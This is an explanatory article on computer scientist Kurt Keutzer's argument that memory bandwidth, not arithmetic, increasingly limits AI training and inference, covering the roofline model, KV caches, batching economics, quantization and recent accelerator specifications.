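# Kurt Keutzer on the memory wall and hardware limits to AI scaling

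## Keutzer and the hardware limits in his 2019 lecture

The memory wall is the point at which data delivery, rather than arithmetic, limits a computer's speed. To train or run a neural network, a chip must move the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from memory to its arithmetic circuits. For decades, chip designers have increased the speed of those circuits faster than memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that can move between memory and the circuits. Kurt Keutzer, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that this gap increasingly holds AI back, most directly in a 2024 paper with colleagues. The gap matters outside chip design because AI developers have improved their models largely by using more compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model), and many forecasts of AI progress assume that they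 can keep doing so.

Keutzer came to AI from chip design. He finished a PhD at Indiana University in 1984 and joined Bell Labs, where he worked on logic synthesis, the software that turns a description of what a circuit should do into logic gates. In 1991 he moved to Synopsys, which sells such software, and became its chief technical officer, according to his biography for the supercomputing conference SC19. He has been a professor at Berkeley since 1998. In 2015 he and his student Forrest Iandola founded DeepScale to build small neural networks for driver assistance, and Tesla bought the company in October 2019. His group also built SqueezeNet, an image-recognition network small enough for phones, and helped spread the training of large networks over more than a thousand processors.

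The record of Keutzer's talks is incomplete. Slides are available for four: a 2019 Berkeley lecture; a 2021 workshop talk, *Efficient Deep Learning is the Key To Privacy (and Security)*, by Dong, Gao and colleagues; a 2022 talk, *Efficient Inference and Training of Large Neural Network Models*, by Dong, Shen and colleagues; and a 2024 keynote, *GenAI Efficiency is About More than Models*, by Allport, Dong and colleagues. The slides credit the whole research group, so any given line may not be Keutzer's own. One interview is available as text, Rangasayee's *A Conversation with a Pioneer of Deep Learning at the Edge* (2023), on the website of SiMa.ai, the chip company Rangasayee heads. There is also video of Keutzer's talk to the chip-design industry, *AI, Machine Learning, Deep Learning* (2021), and audio of a podcast, DAC-Cast's *Meditations on EDA & AI with Kurt Keutzer* (2023). For two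 older talks by Keutzer, *High-Performance Deep Learning* (2016) and a 2018 talk on machine learning for phones, there is little beyond an entry in the conference program.

### Why clock rates stopped rising

Keutzer's lecture on November 4, 2019 sets out the hardware background for students. The course page, UC Berkeley's *Machine Learning Systems (Fall 2019)*, names Suresh Krishna as his co-presenter. The lecture's slides, *Co-Design of Deep Neural Nets And NN Accelerators*, are by Keutzer, Amid and colleagues. The practical question behind them is why anyone should build a special chip for neural networks when ordinary processors have always got faster by themselves.

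Processors got faster by themselves because of Dennard scaling, a rule published by Robert Dennard and his co-authors in 1974, which holds that as transistors shrink, the power they use per unit of area stays the same. This follows from the formula for the power of a switching circuit, which Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law, CPUs (as we know them)*, gives as frequency × *CV*², where *C* is the capacitance that the circuit charges and discharges and *V* is the voltage. If engineers make every dimension of a transistor 1.4 times smaller, capacitance and voltage each fall by a factor of 1.4, and the clock can run 1.4 times faster. Power per transistor then changes by (1/1.4) × (1/1.4²) × 1.4, which is about one half. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip gives off as much heat as before, even though its clock is 40% faster. By Hennessy's count, clock rates rose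 from 3 megahertz to 4 gigahertz over some forty years.

The rule failed in the mid-2000s because voltage stopped falling. Below a certain voltage, transistors leak current even when off. With *V* fixed, the same shrink and the same faster clock leave each transistor using as much power as before, and since there are twice as many of them, the heat doubles. Designers had no practical way to carry that heat off, so they stopped raising the clock speed. Keutzer and colleagues call this the power wall. Even at a constant clock speed, power per area still rises by a factor of about 1.4 with each shrink. By 2011, several research groups expected that future chips would have to leave more than half their circuitry switched off at any moment.

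Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is a separate matter, though people often confuse the two. Gholami and Gonzalez, in *Hardware For Machine Learning*, a 2022 Berkeley lecture that borrows many of Keutzer's slides, show transistor counts still climbing while the speed of a single processor core levels off. David Patterson, a Berkeley computer architect, wrote in the abstract of a 2018 talk that microprocessor performance had improved only 3% in the previous year, and he described Moore's law as ending too. It is probably safer to say that Moore's law was slowing, but the automatic gain in speed had clearly ended.

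If transistors are plentiful and power is scarce, a designer does best to get more useful work from each unit of energy. A general-purpose processor spends much of its energy fetching and decoding instructions, work that a chip built for only one kind of calculation can mostly avoid. In *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, Hennessy and Patterson count such "domain-specific" hardware among the main ways forward for the field.

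Keutzer's own experience gave him a further reason. Between 2007 and 2012 his group had sped up programs for vision, speech and other media by 10 to 55 times, but the programs relied on about twenty different algorithms, and graphics processors (GPUs) suited some of them much better than others. Nobody could have built one chip for all of them. Neural networks then replaced nearly all of these algorithms, and one of the slides reads, "Now it's really clear what to accelerate."

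The GPUs in the lecture show how much specialized hardware can increase speed. Nvidia's K40 of 2013 could do 5 trillion 32-bit operations per second and its V100 of early 2018 could do 15.7 trillion, so about five years of general improvement had tripled the peak compute rate (the most arithmetic operations a chip can do per second). The V100 also had units that only multiply matrices, and these reached 125 trillion operations per second, about eight times the chip's 32-bit rate. Part of that gain came from multiplying 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones.

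### The memory hierarchy

A chip that does that much arithmetic needs a lot of data, and a slide headed "Memory (Bandwidth) Wall" lists how fast each kind of memory can supply it. Keutzer and colleagues adapted the figures from a 2019 presentation by Huawei engineers about one of their AI chips.

| Memory | Size | Bandwidth | Relative to the fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the arithmetic units | Kilobytes to tens of kilobytes per unit | 2,000 TB/s | 1 |
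| Shared buffers on the chip | Hundreds of kilobytes to 1 megabyte | 200 TB/s | 1/10 |
| Global buffer on the chip | Tens of megabytes | 20 TB/s | 1/100 |
| HBM2, off the chip but in the same package | Tens of gigabytes | 1 TB/s | 1/2,000 |

HBM2 is a generation of high-bandwidth memory, in which manufacturers stack memory chips and place them right beside the processor. It was the fast option for off-chip memory in 2019, but it delivered data 2,000 times more slowly than the memory next to the arithmetic units. The last step down the table, from on-chip memory to HBM2, matters most. A network of up to tens of megabytes can stay on the chip, but anything bigger has to come through the 1 TB/s connection, at a twentieth of the speed of the slowest on-chip memory.

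A good part of the lecture is about avoiding that trip. One method puts the entire network on the chip, giving each layer its own circuits with its weights beside them. This is very efficient, but only if the whole network fits. Another method runs the network one layer at a time and fetches the next layer's weights while the current layer computes. It can handle almost any network but moves far more data.

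Designers can also choose which data to keep in place. Google's TPU, a chip for neural networks, loads a block of weights into a grid of arithmetic units and streams the inputs past them. In an academic design called ShiDianNao, each unit instead keeps the running total for one output while weights and inputs come to it. Which method is better depends on the shape of the layer, so Keutzer's group and Samsung designed the Squeezelerator, an accelerator that can switch between the two. They reported that it used up to six times less energy than with either method alone. The saving came from how the data moved, since the arithmetic was the same.

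### The roofline model

How much does slow memory actually cost a given program? For this Keutzer used the roofline model, which Samuel Williams, then a Berkeley graduate student, published with Andrew Waterman and Patterson in 2009. It rests on one property of the program, its arithmetic intensity: the number of arithmetic operations it does per byte moved from memory. The model then caps the program's speed:

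attainable speed = min(peak compute rate, bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph of speed against arithmetic intensity, the first term is a flat ceiling and the second is a line that rises from the left to meet it. Together they look like the outline of a roof. A program under the slope is limited by how fast data arrives, so a faster arithmetic unit would not speed it up. Under the flat part, the limit is the speed of arithmetic.

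A chip might be able to do 128 billion operations per second, with memory that supplies 16 billion bytes per second. A simple program that fetches two 8-byte numbers for every operation has an arithmetic intensity of 1/16 operation per byte. It can therefore do at most 16 billion × 1/16 = 1 billion operations per second, less than 1% of what the chip can do. To reach the chip's full speed, the program would have to do 8 operations for each byte it fetches, so it would have to use each number many times.

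The same sum works on the lecture's larger chips. Keutzer and colleagues put data-center accelerators at very roughly 60 to 150 trillion operations per second. At 100 trillion, a chip that draws on HBM2 at 1 TB/s must do 100 operations per byte to stay busy. If the data is already in the global buffer, 5 are enough. (This mixes figures from different chips, so it is good only for the order of magnitude.)

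Batch size, the number of inputs a chip processes together, changes the result a lot. A data center can collect dozens of images, fetch each weight once and apply it to all of them. A car that has to recognize a pedestrian cannot wait for fifteen more images to arrive. Keutzer and colleagues therefore told designers of chips for the edge (phones, cars and other devices that run models locally) to test them with a batch of one, and warned that the common practice of assuming larger batches gives unrealistic speeds. They also complained that network designers and chip designers exchanged counts of operations and parameters, often for networks that were years out of date. A count of operations leaves out the horizontal axis of the roofline, which is the number of operations per byte of memory traffic.

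### The gains he still expected

Despite these limits, Keutzer estimated at the end of the lecture that accelerators could cut both the latency of neural networks (the wait for a result) and their energy use by 10 to 100 times. An early slide gives much larger figures, 2,500 to 30,000 times more operations per unit of energy than a Snapdragon 835 phone processor. Those figures compare only raw arithmetic, so the closing estimate deserves more weight.

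Some of the gain would come from quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. The basic circuit in these chips multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. It takes the equivalent of about 17,000 logic gates for 32-bit floating-point numbers and about 700 for 4-bit integers, or 24 times fewer, though that factor applies only to the arithmetic circuit and not to the whole chip. Quantization also helps with memory, because a byte from HBM2 holds two 4-bit weights, while a single 32-bit weight fills four bytes. A program on the slope of the roofline, where memory bandwidth limits speed, could in principle run up to eight times faster, if the network stays accurate enough to be useful. In a remark he initialed as his own view, Keutzer called support for low-precision numbers "low hanging fruit."

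The other estimate is that further tuning of the network might bring a factor of 2 if a good accelerator already exists and the network already uses quantization. Designing the network and the chip together for one application might bring a factor of 10.

The lecture's case studies support the first figure fairly well, though if anything they suggest it is too high. After the group built the Squeezelerator, adapting a network to it improved speed and energy by only 30%. In another study, an automatic search designed one network for the iPhone X and another for the Samsung Galaxy S8, with almost equal accuracy. Keutzer and colleagues put the benefit of tuning to the device at 20–25%, but their timings varied more than that. On the iPhone, the network designed for it took 19.84 milliseconds and the Samsung network took 27.53, a saving of 28%. On the Samsung, using the network designed for that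 phone saved only 5%.

The evidence for the factor of 10 is harder to interpret. With the chipmaker Xilinx, the group designed a network and an accelerator together for a small programmable chip. They replaced the usual 3×3 convolutions, in which a small filter slides across the image, with simpler steps that suited the hardware. The system classified 66.3 images per second at 68.3% accuracy. It was 11.6 times faster than an earlier system of similar accuracy and used 6.3 times less energy per image. But the earlier system ran VGG16, a notoriously heavy network, with 8-bit numbers on a different chip. The comparison shows the gain from changing everything at once, without isolating how much came from designing the network and accelerator together.

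The lecture's scope was narrow, too. The summary slide reads "Talk was all CV," meaning computer vision, and the design advice was mostly for small devices that run on 1 milliwatt to 10 watts. The chip figures are now out of date, but the restriction to vision matters more, because convolutions do unusually many operations for each byte they fetch from memory. In one of the lecture's own examples, a 3×3 filter passes over a 14×14 grid and produces a 12×12 one, so the chip uses every weight 144 times for a single image. Each use takes a multiplication and an addition, so with 8-bit weights the chip does 288 operations per byte of weights. The data-center chip above needs only 100 or so to reach its peak speed. A fully connected layer, in which every input has its own weight for every output, uses each weight once per input. With a batch of one, it does 2 operations per byte, and the same chip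 would run at about 2% of its peak.

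## The memory wall argument and how it has held up

Layers that use each weight only once were a side issue in a lecture about vision, but they are the normal case when a language model writes an answer. In *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), Gholami, Yao, Keutzer and three colleagues build on this to argue that the memory wall has become the main bottleneck in AI, particularly in inference (running a trained model to produce answers). They present this as the late arrival of a problem that two computer scientists at the University of Virginia described in the 1990s.

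### The 1995 prediction

Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, asked how long a processor waits, on average, when it needs a piece of data. Recently used data sits in a small, fast memory called a cache. Anything else has to come from the main memory, or DRAM. The average wait is

*t*avg = *p* × *t*c + (1 − *p*) × *t*m

where *p* is the probability that the data is in the cache, and *t*c and *t*m are the times that the cache and the DRAM take. Wulf and McKee assumed that processors were getting faster by 80% a year and DRAM by 7%. Counted in processor cycles, *t*m was therefore growing exponentially, and even a tiny share of cache misses would eventually dominate the average.

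They took a program in which 20% of instructions, or one in five, use memory. Once the average wait exceeds five cycles, memory alone determines the running time, and a faster processor does not help. If the cache catches 99% of requests and a miss took four cycles in 1995, the average wait would be 1.52 cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010. On those assumptions, the wall was less than ten years away.

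In Gholami and colleagues' version of this example, the cache holds 80% of the data, the other 20% comes from DRAM, and DRAM becomes the limit if each fetch takes more than five cycles. Wulf and McKee have the same threshold, but their 20% was the share of instructions that use memory at all, and their cache handled nearly all of those accesses. Their wall came from rare cache misses that became extremely slow. The error has little effect on the 2024 argument, which rests on its own data.

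Wulf and McKee called their own prediction "probably wrong too," and it was partly wrong, since processors stopped getting 80% faster each year once clock rates leveled off. *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, a critique on the Vienna University of Technology's website, disputes another assumption, that the rate of cache misses is fixed, because designers can reduce it. That is a good objection for ordinary programs, but it is much weaker for large language models, whose weights fill tens or hundreds of gigabytes while on-chip memory holds tens of megabytes. A conventional model reads all its weights again for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so nearly every request misses the cache.

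### How fast the gap grew

For the modern version of the argument, Gholami and colleagues fitted growth rates to server hardware, starting with the machine Yann LeCun used to train an early image-recognition network in 1998.

| | Growth every two years | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Peak compute rate | 3.0 times | about 60,000 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 times | about 100 times |
| Bandwidth of links between chips | 1.4 times | about 30 times |

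The last column compounds the middle one ten times, which gives about 59,000 (3.0¹⁰) for compute, 110 (1.6¹⁰) for memory bandwidth and 29 (1.4¹⁰) for the links between chips. Compute outgrew memory bandwidth by a factor of nearly 1.9 every two years, or more than 500 over the whole period. Between 2018 and 2022, the largest language models grew by a factor of about 410 every two years, while the memory of a single GPU only doubled. The links matter because developers had to split these models over many chips, and link bandwidth had grown even more slowly than memory bandwidth.

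Some of the growth in compute probably came from using numbers with fewer bits. Gholami and colleagues credit the move from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic with more than a tenfold gain. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, avoid this by counting only 64-bit operations. On Nvidia's GPUs, these became 80 times faster from 2012 to 2022, while bandwidth grew 17 times. Compute therefore grew 2.4 times every two years and bandwidth 1.8 times, so the gap still widened, but by a factor of about 1.4 every two years instead of 1.9.

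### Why writing is slower than reading

To see how the gap affects language models, Gholami and colleagues profiled three on an Intel server processor, with 8-bit numbers and a batch size of one. BERT-Base and BERT-Large are encoders, which process a whole text at once. GPT-2 is a decoder, which generates text one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. GPT-2 has almost the same design as BERT-Base and does about the same number of operations for a text of a given length. BERT-Large does more operations than either, but GPT-2 was the slowest at every length.

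The difference lies in memory traffic. For a text of 128 tokens, BERT can fetch a weight once and apply it to every token, while GPT-2 has to fetch it 128 times. GPT-2's arithmetic intensity was orders of magnitude lower, which put it far into the memory-bound region of the roofline.

The experiment is small and uses old models. Generating tokens one at a time also adds some overhead unrelated to memory, and the timings do not separate this from the time spent waiting for data. But the experiment probably understates the effect because it ran on a CPU. A CPU's peak compute rate is about a tenth of a GPU's by the paper's own estimate, so less computing capacity sits idle while the CPU waits for data.

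A hypothetical example shows how much of an AI chip's compute can go unused. Suppose a model with 100 billion 8-bit weights, or 100 GB, runs on a chip with 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth and a peak compute rate of 1,000 trillion operations per second. Reading the weights once takes 100 GB ÷ 4,000 GB/s = 25 milliseconds, so with a batch of one the chip can generate at most 40 tokens per second. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 200 billion operations. At 40 tokens per second, the chip performs 8 trillion operations per second, so its utilization (the share of its peak compute rate that it achieves) is 0.8%.

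### Batching and who can afford it

The main objection to the argument is that most data centers serve many users at once. If 125 users are waiting for their next token, the chip in the example can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. The arithmetic then takes 125 × 200 billion ÷ 1,000 trillion = 25 milliseconds, the same time as reading the weights. The program has reached the corner of the roofline, and the chip generates 5,000 tokens per second instead of 40.

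Gholami and colleagues concede in a footnote that their result may not apply to large batches, or to tasks such as summarizing a long document, where most of the work is reading the prompt. A decoder can process all the tokens in a prompt at once, as BERT does with a text. Ma and Patterson say that prompt processing is often limited by compute and token generation by memory, and report that operators often run the two on different servers. They also liken prompt processing to training, so the profiling experiment is good evidence about text generation but rather weak evidence about training.

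Batching requires many simultaneous users, however. A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, works through the example of a model with 1.6 trillion 8-bit weights running on twenty Nvidia H100 chips. For a single user, the arithmetic for one token takes 0.05 milliseconds and reading the weights takes 27 milliseconds, a utilization of about 0.2%. With 100 simultaneous users, utilization could approach 20%, and full utilization would take about 1,000. If each person uses the service for ten minutes a day, that means at least 144,000 customers, and more to keep the chips busy during quiet hours. Someone who wanted to run such a model alone at a reasonable speed might pay a thousand times as much as a customer of a large provider.

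The calculation ignores many overheads, but newer model designs strengthen its conclusion. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks. This saves arithmetic, but each block, or expert, processes fewer of the tokens in a batch. If each token uses 8 of 256 experts, the batch has to be 32 times larger before each expert's weights serve as many tokens as they would in a conventional model.

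### The KV cache

Batching has a limit, which the LessWrong post mentions only in passing. A model uses all the earlier text to write each new token. To avoid recomputing everything, it stores intermediate results for each earlier token in a KV cache (for "keys" and "values") and rereads them for every new token. The users in a batch share the weights, but each has a separate KV cache.

Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size in bytes, with 16-bit numbers, as

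2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

The first 2 stands for one key and one value, and the last for the two bytes of each number. A KV head is a part of a layer that keeps its own keys and values. The cache grows in proportion to the number of tokens. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, whose weights take up 140 GB, the cache is 1.3 GB at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at about 128,000. Roughly a hundred users with short conversations, or only four with very long ones, make the chip read as much cache as weights. A bigger batch doesn't reduce the amount of cache read per user, and Patel and Singh conclude that attention, the step that reads the cache, stays limited by bandwidth at any batch size.

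In the invented example, 125 users with 1 GB of cache each would raise the data read per step from 100 to 225 GB, and the chip would generate about 2,200 tokens per second instead of 5,000. If each user had 40 GB of cache and the chip had 288 GB of memory, only four users would fit. Together they would get about 60 tokens per second, barely more than the single user got at the start.

Model designers have responded by shrinking the key-value cache. In the talk *Serving Intelligence*, Nvidia researcher Sankaralingam compares the memory that various models need for one user with a short text and for 32 users with texts of 128,000 tokens. Llama 3 70B needs 64 GB in the first case and 704 GB in the second. DeepSeek V3, which compresses its stored keys and values, goes from 647 GB to only 784 GB.

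A model with a small cache still benefits from running on more chips, and may benefit more than one with a large cache. Sankaralingam estimates that DeepSeek V3 can write 1,800 tokens per second in total on 8 GPUs and 114,000 on 128, so 16 times as many chips produce 63 times as much text, presumably because the weights leave little room for users' caches on the smaller system. For Llama 3 70B, which has a larger cache, the same increase in chips produces only about 17 times as many tokens. To reach 114,000 tokens per second, DeepSeek V3 needs about 2,700 simultaneous users, each receiving about 42 tokens per second. Sankaralingam also estimates that letting answers arrive 5–10% more slowly can make the system about five times as efficient.

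### What newer chips show

If the gap between compute and bandwidth were still widening by a factor of 1.9 every two years, providers would need larger and larger batches to keep their chips as busy as before. The table gives the peak 16-bit compute rate and bandwidth of Nvidia's main AI chips since 2020. The last column is the compute rate divided by the bandwidth, which is the arithmetic intensity a program needs to reach the chip's full speed.

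| Chip | Year | Trillion operations per second | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 2020 | 312 | 2.04 | 153 |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 3.35 | 296 |
| H200 | 2024 | 990 | 4.8 | 206 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 8 | 281 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 19.2 | 208 |

The figures for the H100, H200 and B200 come from Patel and Singh, those for the A100 from Nvidia's data sheet, and those for Rubin from Nvidia's current specifications. All exclude the doubled rates that chipmakers advertise for sparse calculations, in which the chip skips zeros.

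From the A100 to the B200, the peak compute rate rose 7.2 times and memory bandwidth 3.9 times, so the gap widened by a factor of 1.8. Nvidia announced the B200 in March 2024 and began shipping it in quantity around the end of that year, four to five years after the A100. The 20-year trend would have widened the gap by a factor of 3.5 to 4.8 over that time. The gap widened by a factor of only 1.4 if measured from the first version of the A100, which had 40 GB of slower memory, at 1.56 TB/s.

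Nvidia reports that Rubin is running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, among others. Rubin has a smaller gap between 16-bit compute and memory bandwidth than the B200. None of these chips has exceeded the H100's 296 operations per byte, so by this measure the memory wall has not grown since 2022.

That measure understates how much the gap has grown, however, because Nvidia has put much of Rubin's added arithmetic into shorter numbers. Patel and Singh call quantization, which uses such numbers, the most widely used software method for easing the load on hardware. In 8-bit arithmetic, the A100 could do 624 trillion operations per second and Rubin can do 17,500 trillion, 28 times as many. The operations needed per byte rose from 306 to 911, so the gap tripled in six years, where the old trend would have multiplied it by 6.6. Compute grew 3.0 times every two years, just as Gholami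 and colleagues found for the earlier period, so the gap grew more slowly only because bandwidth grew 2.1 times every two years instead of 1.6.

Google has not done as well. Its TPU v5p of late 2023 needed 166 operations per byte at 16-bit precision, and its Ironwood chip of November 2025 needs 313. The ratio grew by a factor of 1.9 in about two years, which matches the old rate, though two chips are weak evidence of a trend. Links between chips have also improved less than memory. Nvidia's went from 0.6 TB/s on the A100 to 3 TB/s on Rubin, a factor of 5, while memory bandwidth grew by a factor of 9.4.

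In July 2026 Nvidia still gave Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 TB/s. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, reported at the end of October that Nvidia had lowered its bandwidth figures. According to a Hungarian news report, PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, Nvidia cut the figure for memory by 13% and the figure for links between chips by 17%, but left the compute figures unchanged. This is only one product, but the shortfall was in data movement.

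The growth rates in the 2024 paper are too pessimistic about Nvidia's recent memory, but the paper's diagnosis that memory limits token generation does not depend on them. With 8-bit weights and a batch of one, a model still does about 2 operations per byte, which is 0.7% of what it takes to keep an A100 busy and 0.2% of what it takes for Rubin. Nvidia itself described token generation as "fundamentally memory subsystem bound" in its July article. It had already acted on this with the H200, which has the same arithmetic throughput as the H100 but 43% more bandwidth.

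A more radical answer is to keep all the weights in memory on the chip, as the startup Groq did. Each of its chips reads that memory at about 80 TB/s but has only 230 MB of it. Patel and Singh estimate that a 70-billion-weight Llama model needs about 576 chips, which together give each user some 300 tokens per second, ten times as many as an H100. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology, reportedly for about $20 billion, and now sells Groq racks to run alongside Rubin.

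Nvidia got the extra bandwidth on its own chips mainly by using more and better HBM. The A100 has five stacks and the B200 and Rubin have eight, and the latest generation of HBM doubles the number of data connections per stack. These stacks are hard to make. Ma and Patterson calculate that the price of HBM per unit of bandwidth rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, while for ordinary DRAM it fell 55% between 2022 and 2025. Prices for all kinds of memory then jumped in 2026, but Ma and Patterson expect HBM and ordinary DRAM prices to keep diverging in the long run.

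## The cost of training and running models, and Keutzer's case for efficiency

Training and running models takes compute as well as memory. Gholami and colleagues found that between 2018 and 2022 the compute needed to train the largest language models grew by a factor of 750 every two years. Chips become only about 3 times faster in two years, so developers had to get the remaining factor of 250 mostly by using more chips and running them for longer. Keutzer and his co-authors have proposed many ways to reduce these requirements, and almost all of them save one resource by using more of another.

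### Training

Published training costs count only the run that produced the final model. Before that run, developers have to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Gholami and colleagues say that this often takes hundreds of trial runs, which makes the published figures a lower bound, but they do not estimate how much the trials add. Using small models for the trials can limit the added cost, but 200 trials that each used 1% of the final run's compute would still triple the total compute.

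Some training methods need less tuning because they use the curvature of the error as well as its slope, but the ones that Gholami and colleagues discuss take 3 to 4 times as much memory. Microsoft's ZeRO software could free some of that memory by dividing the training records among the chips instead of giving each chip a full copy. Developers can use it to train models 8 times bigger in the same memory.

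Another remedy, rematerialization, uses extra compute to save memory. Training runs each input forward through the network's layers, then works backward to determine how to adjust the weights. The backward pass needs the results from each layer of the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. With rematerialization, the chip stores only some of these results and recomputes the rest when it needs them. Gholami and colleagues cite a memory reduction of up to 5 times for 20% more compute with Checkmate, a system Keutzer co-developed in 2020. The extra arithmetic adds little time if the chip would otherwise be waiting for data. If arithmetic is already the limit, as it often is in training, the run takes up to 20% longer, but the model may fit on fewer chips.

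### Fewer bits per number

Quantization is the remedy that the industry has taken up most widely. In its simplest form, it divides each number *x* by a scale *S* and rounds the result to an integer. With *b* bits, the scale is

*S* = largest |*x*| ÷ (2^(*b*−1) − 1)

Suppose most of the numbers lie between −5 and 5 but one is 70. With 8 bits, *S* is 70/127, or about 0.55, and rounding changes no number by more than 0.28. With 4 bits, *S* is 70/7, or 10, so every number between −5 and 5 becomes zero. A single outlier can therefore make all the other numbers that share its scale inaccurate, and much of the research on quantization is about limiting this effect.

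By 2024, according to Gholami and colleagues, developers could run models using 4-bit integer weights with little loss of accuracy, which made the models up to 8 times smaller and faster than with 32-bit weights. Developers usually start from 16 bits today, so a factor of 4 is more realistic. For example, a model with 70 billion weights shrinks from 140 GB to 35 GB.

In the January 2023 interview, Rangasayee asked Keutzer about the industry's debate over 16-bit and 8-bit floating-point numbers. If a customer insisted that a network would lose accuracy with 8-bit integers, Keutzer replied, "I'll put money on the table: we'll be able to do it int8." He said some large companies were already choosing between 4-bit and 8-bit integers. But he conceded that a customer might need some of the best people in the world to get there.

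The industry has since gone below 8 bits, though largely with floating-point numbers instead of integers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, report that Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, now supports both training and inference at close to 16-bit accuracy. Each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale, so an outlier reduces accuracy only within its group. With the scales included, each number takes about 4.5 bits.

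Training in 4 bits is more surprising than inference, because in 2024 Gholami and colleagues still called training much below 16 bits very challenging. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details efficiency of the NVFP4 format for LLM training*, Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and closely matched an 8-bit version. Nvidia's researchers, quoted in VentureBeat's *Nvidia researchers unlock 4-bit LLM training that matches 8-bit performance*, believe it was the first successful 4-bit training run on several trillion tokens. Nvidia sells the chips that handle this format directly. The model was also small next to the leading models, so the result does not settle whether the largest models can be trained this way. 4-bit inference is already routine enough that Nvidia published a guide in June 2026 to how it made the 4-bit version of its Nemotron 3 Ultra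 model.

Quantization can't go on indefinitely, however. A model that already uses 4 bits can halve them only twice more.

### Fewer weights and different chips

Developers can also remove weights altogether, which is called pruning. Gholami and colleagues say that current methods can remove up to 30% of a network's neurons, or up to 80% of its individual weights, with minimal effect on accuracy. Removing individual weights leaves the remaining ones scattered, so the chip also needs a record of their positions. The simplest record takes one extra bit for every original weight. With 80% of the weights removed, average storage per original 16-bit weight falls from 16 bits to 0.2 × 16 + 1 = 4.2, a 3.8-fold reduction instead of 5-fold. With 4-bit weights, it falls from 4 bits to 1.8, only a 2.2-fold reduction. The savings from pruning and quantization therefore don't simply multiply. Scattered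 weights are also a poor fit for the regular grids of arithmetic units in AI chips.

A smaller model avoids this problem if it is good enough for the task. Gholami and colleagues expect the biggest gains when a model fits entirely on the chip, with speed and energy efficiency improving by orders of magnitude.

Gholami and colleagues also suggest a chip between a CPU and a GPU, with less compute than a GPU but better caching and more DRAM. CPUs have better caches than GPUs and outperform them on tasks that depend on memory bandwidth, such as large recommendation systems, despite a much lower peak compute rate. Whether giving up compute is worthwhile depends on the batch size. If the hypothetical 1,000-trillion-operation chip from the previous section had half as much compute, a single user would notice no difference, but the output for 125 users would fall from 5,000 to 2,500 tokens per second.

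### Cloud and edge

In a 2021 talk at the AAAI workshop *Towards Robust, Secure and Efficient Machine Learning*, Keutzer gave privacy as another reason for efficiency. The slides, by Dong and colleagues, list more than a dozen people, but the program on the workshop's website names him as the speaker. He argued that people who send their speech or photos to a data center lose control of them. The talk's premise was "if you really want privacy you need inference at the edge." Federated learning is a partial solution, in which phones train on their own data and send only changes to the model, but those changes can reveal something about the user. Adding random noise hides more but reduces accuracy.

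The obstacle to running models on a phone is its lack of computing power. The slides list 125,000 trillion operations per second for a TPU pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips, and 5 to 15 trillion for a phone, roughly 10,000 times less. This comparison exaggerates the problem, since a pod can serve a huge number of people and a phone serves one. For language models, the phone's memory is probably the tighter limit. If that memory supplied 80 GB/s, a 4 GB model could generate at most 20 tokens per second, fast enough to read along with. A 35 GB model, if it fit at all, would generate about two tokens per second.

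Dong and colleagues' best example of what efficiency can do is speech recognition. A conventional system on a server took up 87.2 GB, while a newer one on a phone took up 0.18 GB, about 480 times less. The share of words transcribed wrongly fell slightly, from 6.6% to 6.1%, and the delay after the speaker stopped fell from 870 to 780 milliseconds. Google did this work, not Keutzer's group. It replaced separate models of sounds, pronunciation and language with one network trained to do the whole job, rather than compressing the old system.

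The group's own example is SqueezeBERT, a version of BERT for phones. On a Pixel 3 phone, BERT took 1.7 seconds to process a text and SqueezeBERT took 0.39, with almost the same score on a test of language understanding (78.1 against BERT's 78.3). Google's MobileBERT took 0.57 seconds, although it has half as many weights as SqueezeBERT and does 28% fewer operations. The number of operations was again a poor guide to speed, as Keutzer had warned in his 2019 lecture.

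Companies also have a financial reason to use the edge. The slides list a price of $0.86 per million inferences, which is "not a lot, unless you have 1 billion users." If each of those users needed 100 inferences a day, the bill would be $86,000 a day, or about $31 million a year. Running the inferences on users' phones would save the company almost all of that money, but would drain the phones' batteries faster.

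Some applications are poorly suited to edge devices such as phones. Recommendation systems, for example, do little arithmetic, but their tables of products and users' past behavior are too large for a phone's memory. Alibaba split the work between the cloud, which picks a shortlist, and the phone, which chooses from it. Dong and colleagues admit that this is not fully private.

In the 2023 interview, Keutzer disagreed with his Berkeley colleague Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist who had told him that most computation would take place in the cloud. "I don't think it's that simple," Keutzer said, and he predicted that both cloud and edge computing would grow. One reason he worked on the edge was that he thought he could distinguish himself more there, because designers can tailor an edge chip more closely to its narrower job. He could then apply what he learned to the cloud. He also expected some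 training to move to phones, where it could run slowly over several nights.

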